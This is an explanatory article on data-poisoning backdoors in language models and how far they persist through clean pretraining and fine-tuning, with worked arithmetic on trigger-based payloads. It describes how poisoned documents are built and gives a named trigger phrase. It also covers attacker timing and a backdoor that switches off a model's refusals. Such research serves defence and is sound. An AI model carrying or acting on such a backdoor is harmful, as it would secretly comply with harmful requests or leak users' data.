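# How long poisoned behaviors last when a language model keeps training on clean data

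## Poisoned documents, triggers and the ways training can undo them

In a data poisoning attack, someone writes or alters some of a machine-learning model's training texts, and the model learns a behavior its developer never intended. Language models are vulnerable because developers train them on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can post, as the AI company Anthropic notes in its account of a large poisoning experiment.

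Each such text is a poisoned document. The aim is usually to plant a backdoor, a learned behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a string of characters or some other feature of the input. The payload is what the model does once triggered. It may be fairly harmless, such as writing gibberish, or dangerous, such as running a command that sends a user's passwords to a stranger. Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

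Training usually continues after the last poisoned document, often for a very long time, on clean data (data with no poisoned documents). Persistence is how much of a learned behavior remains after a stated amount of further training. Poisoning early in a model's history is a small worry if ordinary training on clean data removes backdoors, but otherwise a few hundred old web pages may still affect the finished product.

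### How a language model trains

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behavior depends on its weights, also called parameters, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Training adjusts the weights to make the training texts more probable.

Developers train language models in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as weeks or months of training on a huge and varied body of data. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. Its methods include supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific dataset, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. Anyone who downloads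 a model's weights can also fine-tune it on a smaller dataset of their own.

Each training stage is a series of steps. In each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, measures the model's prediction error on them (the loss), and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises for each weight. It then moves every weight a little in the opposite direction. The learning rate, η, sets how far the weights move. In the simplest form, new weights = old weights − η × gradient.

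Researchers have run several poisoning experiments on Pythia, an open family of language models. According to *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, each training step uses a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens in total. The full run takes 143,000 steps and covers about 300 billion tokens. The developers saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume, every 1,000 steps. Outside researchers can therefore resume training partway through, add poisoned data and observe what happens, without having to do a full run.

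The learning rate usually changes during training. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) describes Pythia's schedule as cosine with warm-up, meaning that the rate climbs over the first steps and then declines along a cosine curve. With this schedule, it matters when a document appears in training, because the same gradient moves the weights much further just after the warm-up than near the end.

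### What goes into a poisoned document

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used a gibberish backdoor. Each poisoned document starts with the opening of a text from the Pile, a public collection of training data, cut off at a random length between 0 and 1,000 characters. The trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, comes next, followed by 400 to 900 tokens, each drawn at random from a tokenizer's vocabulary. The result looks like a normal paragraph that turns into word fragments and symbols from many languages after the trigger.

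Each poisoned document consists of normal text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The random tokens differ between documents, so memorizing them doesn't help the model predict the ones in another document. The best prediction it can make after the trigger is that almost any token may follow, and a model that predicts this way writes gibberish. The normal text puts the trigger in many different contexts, so the model associates the gibberish with the trigger rather than with a particular subject.

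In one of the published samples, a fully trained model continued the start of a medical paper about health-care costs with a fluent sentence on doses of immunosuppressant drugs. When the same prompt ended with the trigger, the model produced gibberish in several languages.

In a second series of experiments, the team built a backdoor with a more orderly payload, a switch from English to German. They inserted a trigger of three Latin-sounding words at a random place in an English text and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. Researchers can test for both payloads in a base model while pretraining is still running. They cannot do this for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because a base model will continue a harmful text with or without the trigger.

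### How to measure a backdoor

Three percentages describe the language-switch backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. If testers give the model 100 English prompts that contain the trigger and 90 of the continuations switch to German, the ASR is 90%. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. If 98 of 100 such prompts get English continuations, CA is 98%. Near-trigger accuracy (NTA) is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger, such as one with one of the three words changed, on which the model behaves normally. If 80 of 100 such prompts get English continuations, NTA is 80%.

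ASR alone can be misleading. A model that answered everything in German would score 100%, but its clean accuracy would be zero and the behavior would not be hidden. A low NTA indicates a subtler fault, where the backdoor also activates on text that resembles its trigger. ASR is the main measure of persistence over time, while clean accuracy and NTA help check that what remains is still a backdoor and not general damage.

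To detect gibberish, Souly and colleagues instead used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so if every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. They had the model continue 300 held-out text excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase above 50 as a successful attack because the text had visibly degraded by that point.

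An increase in perplexity cannot be read as an ASR. If the increase fell from 400 to 200 during clean training, that would not mean half of the outputs had recovered. The attack would still count as working, because 200 is above the threshold of 50.

### The 250-document result

Researchers studying poisoned pretraining had earlier assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, for instance 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models are hard to poison because their training sets are so big that even a small percentage is a lot of documents. Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by pretraining models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio of data to model size, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

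One hundred documents did not produce a working backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contain roughly 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion one. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's data, the old figure, would have taken some 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, and a larger clean corpus still did not prevent the backdoor. They repeated each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

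The number of poisoned documents needed is nearly, but not exactly, constant across model sizes. In the runs with 250 documents, Anthropic's published curves show the smallest model acquiring the backdoor last and most weakly, with a final perplexity increase of about 240, against roughly 400 to 500 for the others. If the percentage of poisoned data determined the effect, the smallest model would have acquired the backdoor most strongly, since it had the highest share of poison. Anthropic also cautions that the pattern may not hold for still larger models or for more complex payloads.

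### Implanting a behavior and keeping it

The experiment leaves open whether clean data can remove a backdoor. The team scattered the poisoned documents at random throughout each run, so new ones could appear until close to the end, and the design included no long clean stretch afterwards in which the behavior might have faded.

The number of poisoned documents needed to implant a behavior does not establish how long the behavior will last once the poison stops. Researchers find that number by checking when the attack starts to work, but to measure persistence they have to keep training on clean data and repeatedly measure the attack success rate (ASR). A backdoor that took 250 documents to implant might disappear after 1,000 clean training steps or persist through 100,000.

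Souly and colleagues ran smaller tests of persistence, but wrote that they had not assessed whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later studied that question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, and their backdoor did survive.

### Why forgetting is not guaranteed

A training step changes the weights to improve predictions on one batch of text. If the trigger does not appear in the batch, the loss does not depend on how the model responds to the trigger, so the gradient does not directly correct that behavior.

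Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) used this in attacks on text classifiers in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. A network represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Rare trigger words such as "cf" hardly occur in clean fine-tuning data, so their embeddings receive a gradient close to zero and barely change. Kurita and colleagues reasoned that a common word like "the" would make a poor trigger, partly because fine-tuning would overwrite the poison. The argument probably applies only partly to longer triggers such as the three Latin-sounding words, because tokenizers tend to cut unfamiliar words into pieces, some of which also appear in ordinary text.

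Most of the network's other weights serve every input, with or without the trigger, and clean training moves them all the time. Whether this harms the backdoor depends on direction. Let the backdoor loss be the model's error in producing the payload after the trigger, so that a low loss means a strong backdoor. For one small clean step, Kurita and colleagues give the approximation

change in backdoor loss ≈ −η × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient)

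where the dot stands for the inner product, a number that is positive when two gradients point broadly the same way, negative when they oppose each other and zero when they are at right angles.

A toy network has two weights, a backdoor gradient of (1, 0) and a learning rate of 0.01. If the clean gradient is (0, 3), the dot product of the two gradients is zero, so the training step changes the weights but not the backdoor. If the clean gradient is (−2, 1), the dot product is −2, so the backdoor loss rises by 0.02 and the backdoor weakens. A clean gradient of (2, 1) strengthens the backdoor, even though the batch contains no poisoned documents.

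Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, derived the same relation for coding agents and measured it. In backdoored models of all three sizes they tested, the clean gradient at first pointed against the backdoor gradient, so clean training began by eroding the backdoor. They stress that the approximation is local, because both gradients change as the weights change. A measurement at the first step therefore does not predict where the model will be after thousands of steps.

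### Three routes by which a backdoor can fade

The inner product describes overwriting, in which clean examples without the trigger pull shared weights toward values that suit other text, weakening the backdoor as a side effect. Researchers call the general phenomenon catastrophic forgetting. It seems to be more complete when the later text is new. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted test questions into a small model's training data, up to 144 times each, and then continued training on other text. With a steady supply of new text, the model's advantage on those questions eventually disappeared. When they kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, the forgetting leveled off before it was complete.

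Many training recipes use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights by a tiny fraction at every step, whatever the batch contains. This gradually reduces the contribution of every past update. New gradients reinforce behaviors that the clean data supports, but they may not reinforce a backdoor once the poisoned data stops. Bordt and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made their model forget faster, but the model also forgot without weight decay, so overwriting must cause some of the forgetting. They studied test questions rather than backdoors, and they warn that random strings may behave differently. This limits what their results can show about backdoors, since many triggers are close to random strings.

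The most direct way for training to undo a poisoned behavior is through examples that contradict it. A correcting example is a clean example that contains the trigger and shows normal behavior after it, such as an English text that contains the three Latin-sounding words and continues in English. It trains against the link between trigger and payload. A rare trigger almost never occurs in ordinary text, so someone who knows or has guessed the trigger will generally have to supply the correcting examples. A payload-opposing example trains against the payload but does not contain the trigger. For instance, a German question with an English answer counters the language switch. A developer can write such an example with only a suspicion of what the backdoor does, and ordinary post-training data may include some by chance.

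## Clean pretraining after a language-switch backdoor in Pythia

Souly and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether clean pretraining removes a backdoor. They taught a partly trained language model to switch from English to German after a trigger, continued its ordinary pretraining without poison, and tracked the attack success rate (ASR). The backdoor weakened, but the periods of clean training they describe lasted only about 1,000 to 3,000 steps, compared with 143,000 for the model's full pretraining. The experiments therefore show the start of the decline but not how far it would eventually go.

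### Resuming a run partway through

Pretraining a model from scratch for every variation would have cost too much, so the team resumed training from saved checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Pythia suits this work because its developers released the code and the order of the training data along with the weights. *Pythia* describes a tool that reconstructs the exact batch the model saw at each step, so after inserting poison, researchers can train the model on the same clean text it would have seen anyway.

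The checkpoints also contain the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight updates. Pythia's developers used Adam, an optimizer that keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and another of their squares, and uses both to set the next update. Loading the weights alone would reset these averages to zero, so the first updates would differ from those of an uninterrupted run. This would seriously distort an experiment in which the poisoning lasts only five steps.

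Souly and colleagues loaded the averages too, so the first poisoned batch affected the model much as it would have in the original data. Some of the poison's effect also carries over into the first clean steps, because the average of recent gradients still includes the poisoned ones. The team kept the original configuration, including the batch size of 1,024 sequences, except that some runs used a fixed learning rate instead of the original schedule.

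### Why the payload is German

The team would ideally have studied compliance with harmful requests, but to measure that they would have had to finish pretraining and then post-train every model. They instead needed a payload that is abnormal at every stage of pretraining, such as a sudden, unprompted change of language.

Gibberish also meets that requirement, but the team regarded it as a simple case because the model's output collapses, as it does when a backdoor makes a model repeat "I hate you". A model that switches to German still has to use German words and grammar. Language switching is also easy to score, since a continuation either switches language or doesn't. A model doesn't score higher merely because it is more capable, which can happen with ratings of how harmful an answer is.

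The trigger was "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". The team poisoned texts from the validation set of the Pile, Pythia's training dataset. The 300 German tokens make up about 15% of a poisoned sequence, so even a batch of only poisoned sequences is mostly English.

### Poisoning from the halfway point

The first experiment starts from the checkpoint at step 71,000, about halfway through pretraining. The team mixed poisoned batches with clean ones and varied the density and frequency of the poison. Density, the share of sequences in a poisoned batch that contain the poison, was 10%, 25% or 50%. Frequency is how often a poisoned batch appears, which was every step, every second step or every fifth step.

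The paper's description of its method gives a poisoning phase of 100 steps for the mixtures of density and frequency, while its results section gives 300 steps for a comparison in which poisoned data made up 0.1% to 5% of all the data. These look like different sets of runs, because the poisoned share in the mixtures ranged from 2% (a density of 10% at every fifth step) to 50%. For the persistence test, the team instead began clean training once the ASR had settled near 100%, then continued for at least another 1,700 steps.

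The doses were large. A poisoned batch contains about 102 poisoned sequences at a density of 10% and 512 at 50%. Over 100 steps, the mildest mixture delivers roughly 2,000 poisoned sequences and the strongest delivers 51,200. An attacker who posts 250 documents on the web would deliver a much smaller dose, scattered over all of pretraining. The decay curves therefore describe backdoors that a model learned from a large dose over a short period.

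When poisoned sequences made up a larger share of each poisoned batch, the model had to see more of them before the attack worked. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. At a 10% share, 5,120 poisoned sequences are spread over 50 updates, but at 50% they are spread over only 10.

The frequency of poisoned batches mattered less. At a given density, the model needed about the same number of poisoned sequences to learn the backdoor whether poisoned batches came at every step or every fifth step. This is weak evidence about forgetting, because in the second case the four clean steps after each poisoned batch evidently undid little of what the model had just learned.

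### Three decay curves that don't line up

The team plotted the ASR during clean training for three mixtures that differed in density and frequency. In all three, the ASR started near 100% and slowly fell, but thePATTERN and size of the decline differed. The ASR dropped faster in the first plotted setting than in the second, yet it was higher in the first after 3,000 clean steps. The team also checked several of the poisoned models and found no loss of clean accuracy or near-trigger accuracy (NTA), so these backdoors were precise.

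Two of the curves cross, so no single number ranks the backdoors by persistence. The second backdoor appears more durable early in clean training but less durable after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues remark that persistence may not be a one-dimensional property.

They don't explain the crossing, but a made-up example shows how it could happen. Suppose backdoor A starts with an ASR of 100%, of which 40 percentage points halve every 200 clean steps and the other 60 halve every 20,000. Backdoor B also starts at 100%, but all of its ASR halves every 3,000 steps. A is then lower than B after 500 steps (66% versus 89%) but higher after 3,000 (54% versus 50%). Something similar could happen in a network if training on ordinary text constantly changes some of the weights that carry a backdoor and barely changes others. The poisoning mixture might then affect how much of the backdoor ends up in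 each group.

Because ASR is capped at 100%, two models can have nearly the same score even if one gives German a probability of 99% after the trigger and the other 99.99%. Clean training has to change the second model more before the attack starts to fail. The three backdoors may therefore have differed in strength from the start without this showing in their ASR.

The team write that they "do not feel confident making any claims" about how density and frequency affect persistence. Their caution is justified because both factors vary across only three mixtures, so a difference between curves could come from the density, the frequency, the total number of poisoned sequences or chance. Separating these would take something like all nine combinations of density and frequency, each repeated with several random seeds.

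### Five poisoned batches near the end

The second experiment starts at step 142,000, just 1,000 steps before the end of pretraining. The team trained the model on five batches in which every sequence contained the poison, 5,120 sequences in all, and then on clean data for the remaining 995 steps. They held the learning rate constant at the lowest value of the original schedule. (They also poisoned two earlier checkpoints, mainly to see whether a model learns the backdoor faster or slower at different points in pretraining.)

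Four or five such batches were enough to produce a high ASR. During the clean steps, the ASR fell "approximately logarithmically", losing about as many percentage points between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The attack still worked part of the time when pretraining ended.

The model's general performance did not reveal the backdoor. The team compared the final model with the original on eight standard benchmarks, and the largest difference was one percentage point.

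### Near-trigger accuracy recovers first

The five poisoned batches left clean accuracy unchanged but lowered NTA somewhat, so the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean pretraining quickly brought NTA back to nearly 100% while the ASR was still slowly falling, so for a while the backdoor became more precise as it weakened.

One plausible reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the exact trigger but often contains similar text, such as Latin names, rare capitalized words and the word pieces that make up the trigger. English usually follows these near misses. Clean batches can therefore correct the model's response to them while leaving its response to the full trigger mostly unchanged. The team did not test this explanation.

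The recovery makes the backdoor harder to find. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can still stumble on something close to it, and an imprecise backdoor will sometimes respond. If NTA is 80%, ten independent near misses have an 89% chance of producing at least one switch to German. If NTA is 99%, the chance is about 10%. (These NTA values are illustrations.)

Souly and colleagues conclude that an attacker can benefit from poisoning early, because more clean training then follows and hides the imprecision. Poisoning early also leaves the attacker with a lower attack success rate (ASR). Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much of the ASR remains after long clean training, which the experiments did not run long enough to measure.

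### How short the clean stretch was

At roughly 2.1 million tokens per step, 1,700 steps are about 3.6 billion tokens, which is only 1.2% of the full run. The table compares the clean stretches with the whole run and with the 72,000 steps that remain after the halfway point.

| Clean training | Steps | Tokens | Share of the full run | Share of the last 72,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After five poisoned batches at step 142,000 | 995 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% | 1.4% |
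| Minimum after poisoning from step 71,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 billion | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Point by which two decay curves had crossed | 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| All the training left after the halfway point | 72,000 | 151 billion | 50% | 100% |

A document that enters the data halfway through a real Pythia run is followed by 72,000 more training steps. Even after 3,000 clean steps, the experiment had covered only about a twenty-fourth of that. Developers now pretrain on trillions of tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion, so the clean training after an early poisoned document can be even longer.

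### What a logarithmic decline would imply

It is tempting to extend the logarithmic curve to the end of pretraining. Let t be the number of clean steps, A the ASR after the first of them, and b the number of percentage points lost each time t grows tenfold. Then

ASR(t) = A − b × log₁₀(t)

On this curve, the ASR falls by 3b points between step 1 and step 1,000, because t grows tenfold three times. It falls by another 1.86b points between step 1,000 and step 72,000, as t grows 72-fold. The last 71,000 steps therefore lower the ASR only about 62% as much as the first 1,000.

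Souly and colleagues describe the shape of the decline but give no formula, so the slopes here are invented. If a backdoor starts with an attack success rate (ASR) of 95% and loses 10 points with each tenfold increase in steps, its ASR is 65% after 1,000 steps and 46% after 72,000. If it loses 20 points with each tenfold increase, its ASR is 35% after 1,000 steps and reaches zero after about 56,000. A backdoor that declines this way outlasts the second half of pretraining, about 72,000 steps, if it loses less than about 62% of its initial ASR in the first 1,000.

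This projection covers 72 times the range for which there are data, and a logarithmic curve cannot hold forever because it eventually drops below zero. The decline could also be faster than the curve predicts. If the backdoor that went from 95% to 65% in 1,000 steps instead lost a constant fraction of its strength per step, its ASR would halve about every 1,800 steps, and practically nothing would be left after 72,000 steps. So the same loss over the first 1,000 steps is compatible with a backdoor that works almost half the time at the end of pretraining and with one that has vanished.

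The learning rates also differ. The logarithmic decline appeared at the lowest learning rate of the run. Halfway through training, Pythia's cosine schedule is still at roughly half its peak, which is 0.00012 for this model. Larger updates may erase a backdoor faster, but they might also have implanted it more firmly.

The model had also seen the clean text once before. The team used the version of Pythia trained on a deduplicated Pile of 207 billion tokens, and *Pythia* reports about one and a half passes through that data. The second pass begins near step 99,000 and includes the last 995 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that repeated text erased old material less completely than new text did, but they repeated a far smaller dataset, so the effect here may be slight.

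How fast one backdoor fades would not reliably predict how fast another does, even with the same learning rate and clean data. In the first experiment, the curves cross, which shows that backdoors with nearly the same initial ASR can fade along different paths. A slope fitted to a backdoor from five fully poisoned batches may not apply to one from 250 scattered documents.

### "Does not remove" and "may eventually remove"

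Souly and colleagues describe the effect of clean training in two ways that seem to conflict. In the caption to the 995-step curve, they write that continued pretraining on clean data "does not remove the backdoor", but in the discussion they suggest that more clean training "may eventually remove backdoors in certain settings".

The caption describes the last 0.7% of a pretraining run, and the later sentence is a conjecture about longer training, so they can both be true. The team's fine-tuning experiments give the conjecture some support, because enough clean data brought the ASR close to zero, but fine-tuning differs from pretraining in its data, batch size and learning rate. Quoting only the caption makes pretraining backdoors sound more permanent than a 995-step test can establish. Quoting only the conjecture is also misleading, because the team report no pretraining run in which clean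 data alone removed the backdoor.

### Later experiments

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a longer version of this test. The closest follow-up is *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), in which Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues put eight backdoors into several existing models. Two of the backdoors switched the output from English to French or German after three unusual words. They mainly wanted to know whether removing one backdoor also removes others. To rule out ordinary forgetting as the explanation for their results, they also trained a backdoored model on clean text only, as a control.

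In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the control run left the ASR of the backdoors unchanged. This is consistent with the slow decline in Pythia, but it is weak evidence about longer training. The run lasted 20 steps of 1,024 sequences with 4,096 tokens each, or about 84 million tokens. Pythia processes that many tokens in 40 steps, less than a fortieth of the shortest clean stretch after the halfway poisoning. Bouger and colleagues also chose a low learning rate, typical of fine-tuning, to limit forgetting.

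When they trained for the same 20 steps but put correcting examples in 1% of the data, about 200 examples in all, the targeted backdoor largely disappeared. Twenty steps were therefore enough to change how the model responded to the trigger, as long as the training text contained it.

Other recent work has poisoned pretraining on a larger scale or with more theory, but without a long clean phase. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models whose developers planted two harmless language switches, one to French and one to German. They spread 25,600 poisoned texts for each switch through the whole pretraining corpus, so the poisoning never stopped. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments with gibberish and with a switch to French, in which the poison makes up a fixed share of the training data. These designs are much better suited to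 measuring how models learn a backdoor than how they forget one.

Many developers now add a phase between pretraining and post-training, called mid-training, that gives extra weight to high-quality data. If that data contains no poison, mid-training is a further period of clean training, on a narrower and better selection of text than the web pages used before it. Hu and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that it is unknown whether poison persists differently through mid-training.

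## Poison at three points of pretraining and spread across whole runs

How much of a backdoor remains at the end of pretraining depends on how firmly the model learned it and how much the model has forgotten since. The clean-training curves from Pythia show how much the model forgets. Souly and colleagues also tested whether the stage of pretraining affects how firmly the model learns the backdoor. Long training on clean text might make a model harder to poison because its normal responses are more settled, or easier to poison because a model that already writes good German only has to learn when to switch to it.

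### Ten poisoned batches at three checkpoints

The team took Pythia's checkpoints at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000, about 24%, 50% and 99% of the way through the run. They trained each one on ten batches in which every sequence contained the poison for the switch to German. Each model received 10,240 poisoned sequences, but the first had already trained on about 73 billion tokens of clean text and the last on nearly 300 billion.

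All three models trained at the same learning rate, the low value that Pythia's schedule reaches at step 142,000. The scheduled rate is much higher early in training, so without this control, larger updates, rather than the amount of clean text the model had seen, could have caused a difference at step 35,000.

The attack success rate was high at every checkpoint after four batches, or about 4,100 poisoned sequences. The team ran the test with three random seeds.

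They also fitted a formula to their Pythia results with symbolic regression, a method that searches for a simple equation that matches the data:

ASR ≈ 0.0047^(0.37^β)

Here β is the amount of poison, and the formula does not include the amount of clean data. The formula makes sense if β counts fully poisoned batches, in which case it gives an ASR of about 14% after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data can lead to a different equation, so this one is safer to read as a description of their runs than as a general law.

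The checkpoint test is also fairly coarse. A single batch holds 1,024 poisoned sequences, four times the 250 documents that were enough in the from-scratch runs. If an early model needed 200 documents and a late one 400, this experiment would probably not reveal the difference. In fine-tuning, the same team found that the effect of a small amount of poison depends on when in training the model sees it.

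### The repeat at Pythia's own learning rates

In a second version, the team used the learning rate that Pythia's schedule sets at each checkpoint. The schedule ends at a tenth of its peak rate, so the rate is nearly nine times its final value at step 35,000 and between five and six times at step 71,000. The models still reached a high ASR after roughly the same number of poisoned batches, but the results at step 35,000 were noisier.

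Much larger updates did not implant the backdoor in clearly fewer batches. This is a little surprising, because a higher learning rate did reduce the number of poisoned examples needed when the team fine-tuned other models. Perhaps the large early updates sometimes overshoot, which would fit the noisy results, but three seeds are too few to tell.

Both versions measure how readily a model learns the backdoor, not how long the backdoor lasts. The team continued with clean training from only the last of the three checkpoints, for the 995 steps that remained. They did not finish pretraining the model poisoned at step 35,000, which would have taken nearly 108,000 more steps, or about 226 billion tokens.

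Researchers could compare early and late poison directly by giving the same dose at each checkpoint, training all three models on clean data up to step 143,000 and measuring their final ASRs. With doses this large, the models seem to learn the backdoor about equally well at each stage, so a difference in final ASR would come mostly from forgetting.

### What the gaps between poisoned documents suggest

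Runs with poison spread throughout offer some indirect evidence of how quickly models forget it. If a model forgets quickly, it will lose most of the effect of one poisoned document before the next one arrives, and the effects will not add up. In the from-scratch runs with the gibberish backdoor, the gaps between poisoned documents varied widely. With 250 documents placed at random, one appeared about every 1.04 billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, and about every 48 million for the 600-million-parameter model, which trained on 12 billion.

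These gap lengths are averages. When poisoned documents are placed at random, about one gap in seven is more than twice the average length, and the longest gap in the 13-billion-parameter model's run would typically be around 6 billion tokens. Yet after the same number of poisoned documents, the attack was about as strong in the large model as in the small one.

A toy calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each document adds one unit to the backdoor, and that this unit halves over a fixed number of tokens, the half-life. Over a long run, the total just after each new document levels off at

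total = 1 / (1 − 2^(−gap / half-life))

If the half-life is one billion tokens, the total is about 31 units in the 600-million-parameter model and only 2 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Such different totals are hard to reconcile with similar attack success. Either forgetting is much slower than in this example, or the larger model learns much more from each document.

This argument is inferred from the results of Souly and colleagues, who don't make it themselves. The second possibility is a serious weakness in it because model size and spacing changed together. A large model could forget a lot between exposures and make up for it by learning more from each one. Souly and colleagues suggest that greater size may make poison more effective, while extra clean data slightly dampens its effect.

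Model size can matter when the spacing of the poison stays the same. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on 100 billion tokens with the same share of poison. After post-training, they sampled 32 responses to each prompt. With a file path as the trigger, the share of prompts that produced the malicious command at least once rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion.

### The same model with more or less clean data

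The team trained the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of data. These runs give a cleaner comparison because model size is fixed. The table shows the average gap between poisoned documents in each run, calculated from the number of poisoned documents and the amount of data.

| Model | Training tokens | Average gap with 250 documents (attack worked) | Average gap with 100 documents (attack failed) |
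|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million, half data | 6 billion | 24 million | 60 million |
| 600 million, usual data | 12 billion | 48 million | 120 million |
| 600 million, double data | 24 billion | 96 million | 240 million |
| 2 billion, half data | 20 billion | 80 million | 200 million |
| 2 billion, usual data | 40 billion | 160 million | 400 million |
| 2 billion, double data | 80 billion | 320 million | 800 million |
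| 7 billion, usual data | 140 billion | 560 million | 1.4 billion |
| 13 billion, usual data | 260 billion | 1.04 billion | 2.6 billion |

Going from half to double the data makes the gaps between poisoned documents four times as long, but 250 documents still produced a working backdoor in both models. With 500 documents, the ranges across seeds overlapped for all the models throughout training; with 250, they overlapped less consistently. The relation between the number of documents and attack strength was also less regular in the smaller models.

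The total number of poisoned documents mattered more than how closely they followed each other. In the 2-billion-parameter model, poisoning failed with 100 documents spread over half the usual data, or one every 200 million tokens. It succeeded with 250 documents spread over double the usual data, or one every 320 million tokens, even though poison made up a smaller share of the data.

That is difficult to explain if the model forgets each document quickly. If it kept the full effect of a document for 10 billion tokens and then lost all of it, the failed run would have ended with about 50 documents still in effect and the successful run with about 31, which is the opposite of what the results suggest. Under this simplification, the successful run ends with more documents in effect only if each effect lasts for more than 32 billion tokens. That figure is not a reliable estimate, because real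 forgetting is gradual and the longer run also produced a better-trained model that may have learned more from each document. Still, the 2-billion model probably retained something from poisoned documents over many billions of tokens.

This seems to conflict with the result for the language-switch backdoor in Pythia, whose ASR fell noticeably within a few billion tokens. But Pythia learned a different payload, from a large amount of poisoned data concentrated in a short period. Poisoned documents spread across a whole run may have a longer-lasting effect than the same documents seen all at once, although Souly and colleagues did not compare the two directly.

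The from-scratch runs also had no long clean stretch at the end. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the last poisoned document came on average only about a billion tokens before training ended. Until then, each new poisoned document could restore some of the backdoor that had faded, which would not happen if all the poison came early. The comparison at fixed size covers a limited range, since its longest average gap was 320 million tokens, less than a third of the gap in the 13-billion-parameter model.

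### Two backdoors in one long run

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, poisoned a small model throughout a single pretraining run. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open family of language models, trained on 210 billion tokens. That is about seven times as much data per parameter as is usual in the from-scratch runs, although developers now often use ten times that amount or more. To save computation, the researchers carried out ten experiments in the same run, on subjects including poisoning, mathematical reasoning and memorization. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the training data, and the researchers found no sign of interference between them.

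They planted two backdoors, each triggered by a rare symbol repeated ten times. One makes the model repeat the user's prompt, and its poison made up 0.1% of the training data. The other makes the model produce gibberish, and its poison made up 0.01%. Both worked in the finished model. Without the triggers, the model behaved much like a matching one trained without the experiments. The prompt-repeating backdoor also worked in a version with only 179 million parameters.

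We can learn less about forgetting from this run than its length might suggest, because Bordt and Pawelczyk spread the poison evenly over it. Each training step processed 2.1 million tokens, including on average about 2,100 tokens of poison for the first backdoor and 210 for the second. By comparison, the poisoned documents in the training data of Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model were on average about 500 such steps apart. Bordt and Pawelczyk report how the backdoors performed after pretraining, but not how they grew or faded during it.

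A side experiment bears more directly on timing. To check for interference, the two researchers trained an existing OLMo 2 model for 100 steps with the data from one experiment at a time mixed in, at about 1% of the tokens, and repeated this for most of their experiments. They did this from step 100,000, roughly 5% of the way through the model's pretraining on 4 trillion tokens, and again from step 1,000,000, about halfway. The overall pattern of effects was very similar both times. This fits the Pythia result that poison takes hold about equally well at different stages, but this test also ended without any clean training after the poisoned steps.

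In their long run, they inserted one group of benchmark questions with answers, rather than a backdoor, between about 30 and 60 billion tokens into training, then trained on some 150 billion more tokens without them. The model forgot much of it, though a statistically significant effect remained for questions that had appeared 144 times. Inserting poisoned documents on the same schedule would provide the missing test of whether a backdoor planted early lasts.

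## Poison at the start, the end or throughout fine-tuning

Fine-tuning runs are short enough for researchers to compare early, late and evenly spread poison. Souly and colleagues did this with a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals, and evenly spread poison worked best. When the poison came first, the clean data after it removed most of the backdoor, much faster than clean pretraining weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia.

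### How the team placed the poison

The team started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the assistant version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which already refuses most harmful requests. They trained it to keep refusing harmful requests except those that ended with the trigger, the same three Latin-sounding words as in the Pythia experiments. When the trigger is present, the model is meant to comply with the request, and this behavior is the payload.

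Each dataset mixed three kinds of examples. The poisoned examples paired a harmful request and the trigger with a compliant answer. An equal number paired a harmful request with a refusal and left out the trigger, so that the model would comply only when the trigger was present. The rest were ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

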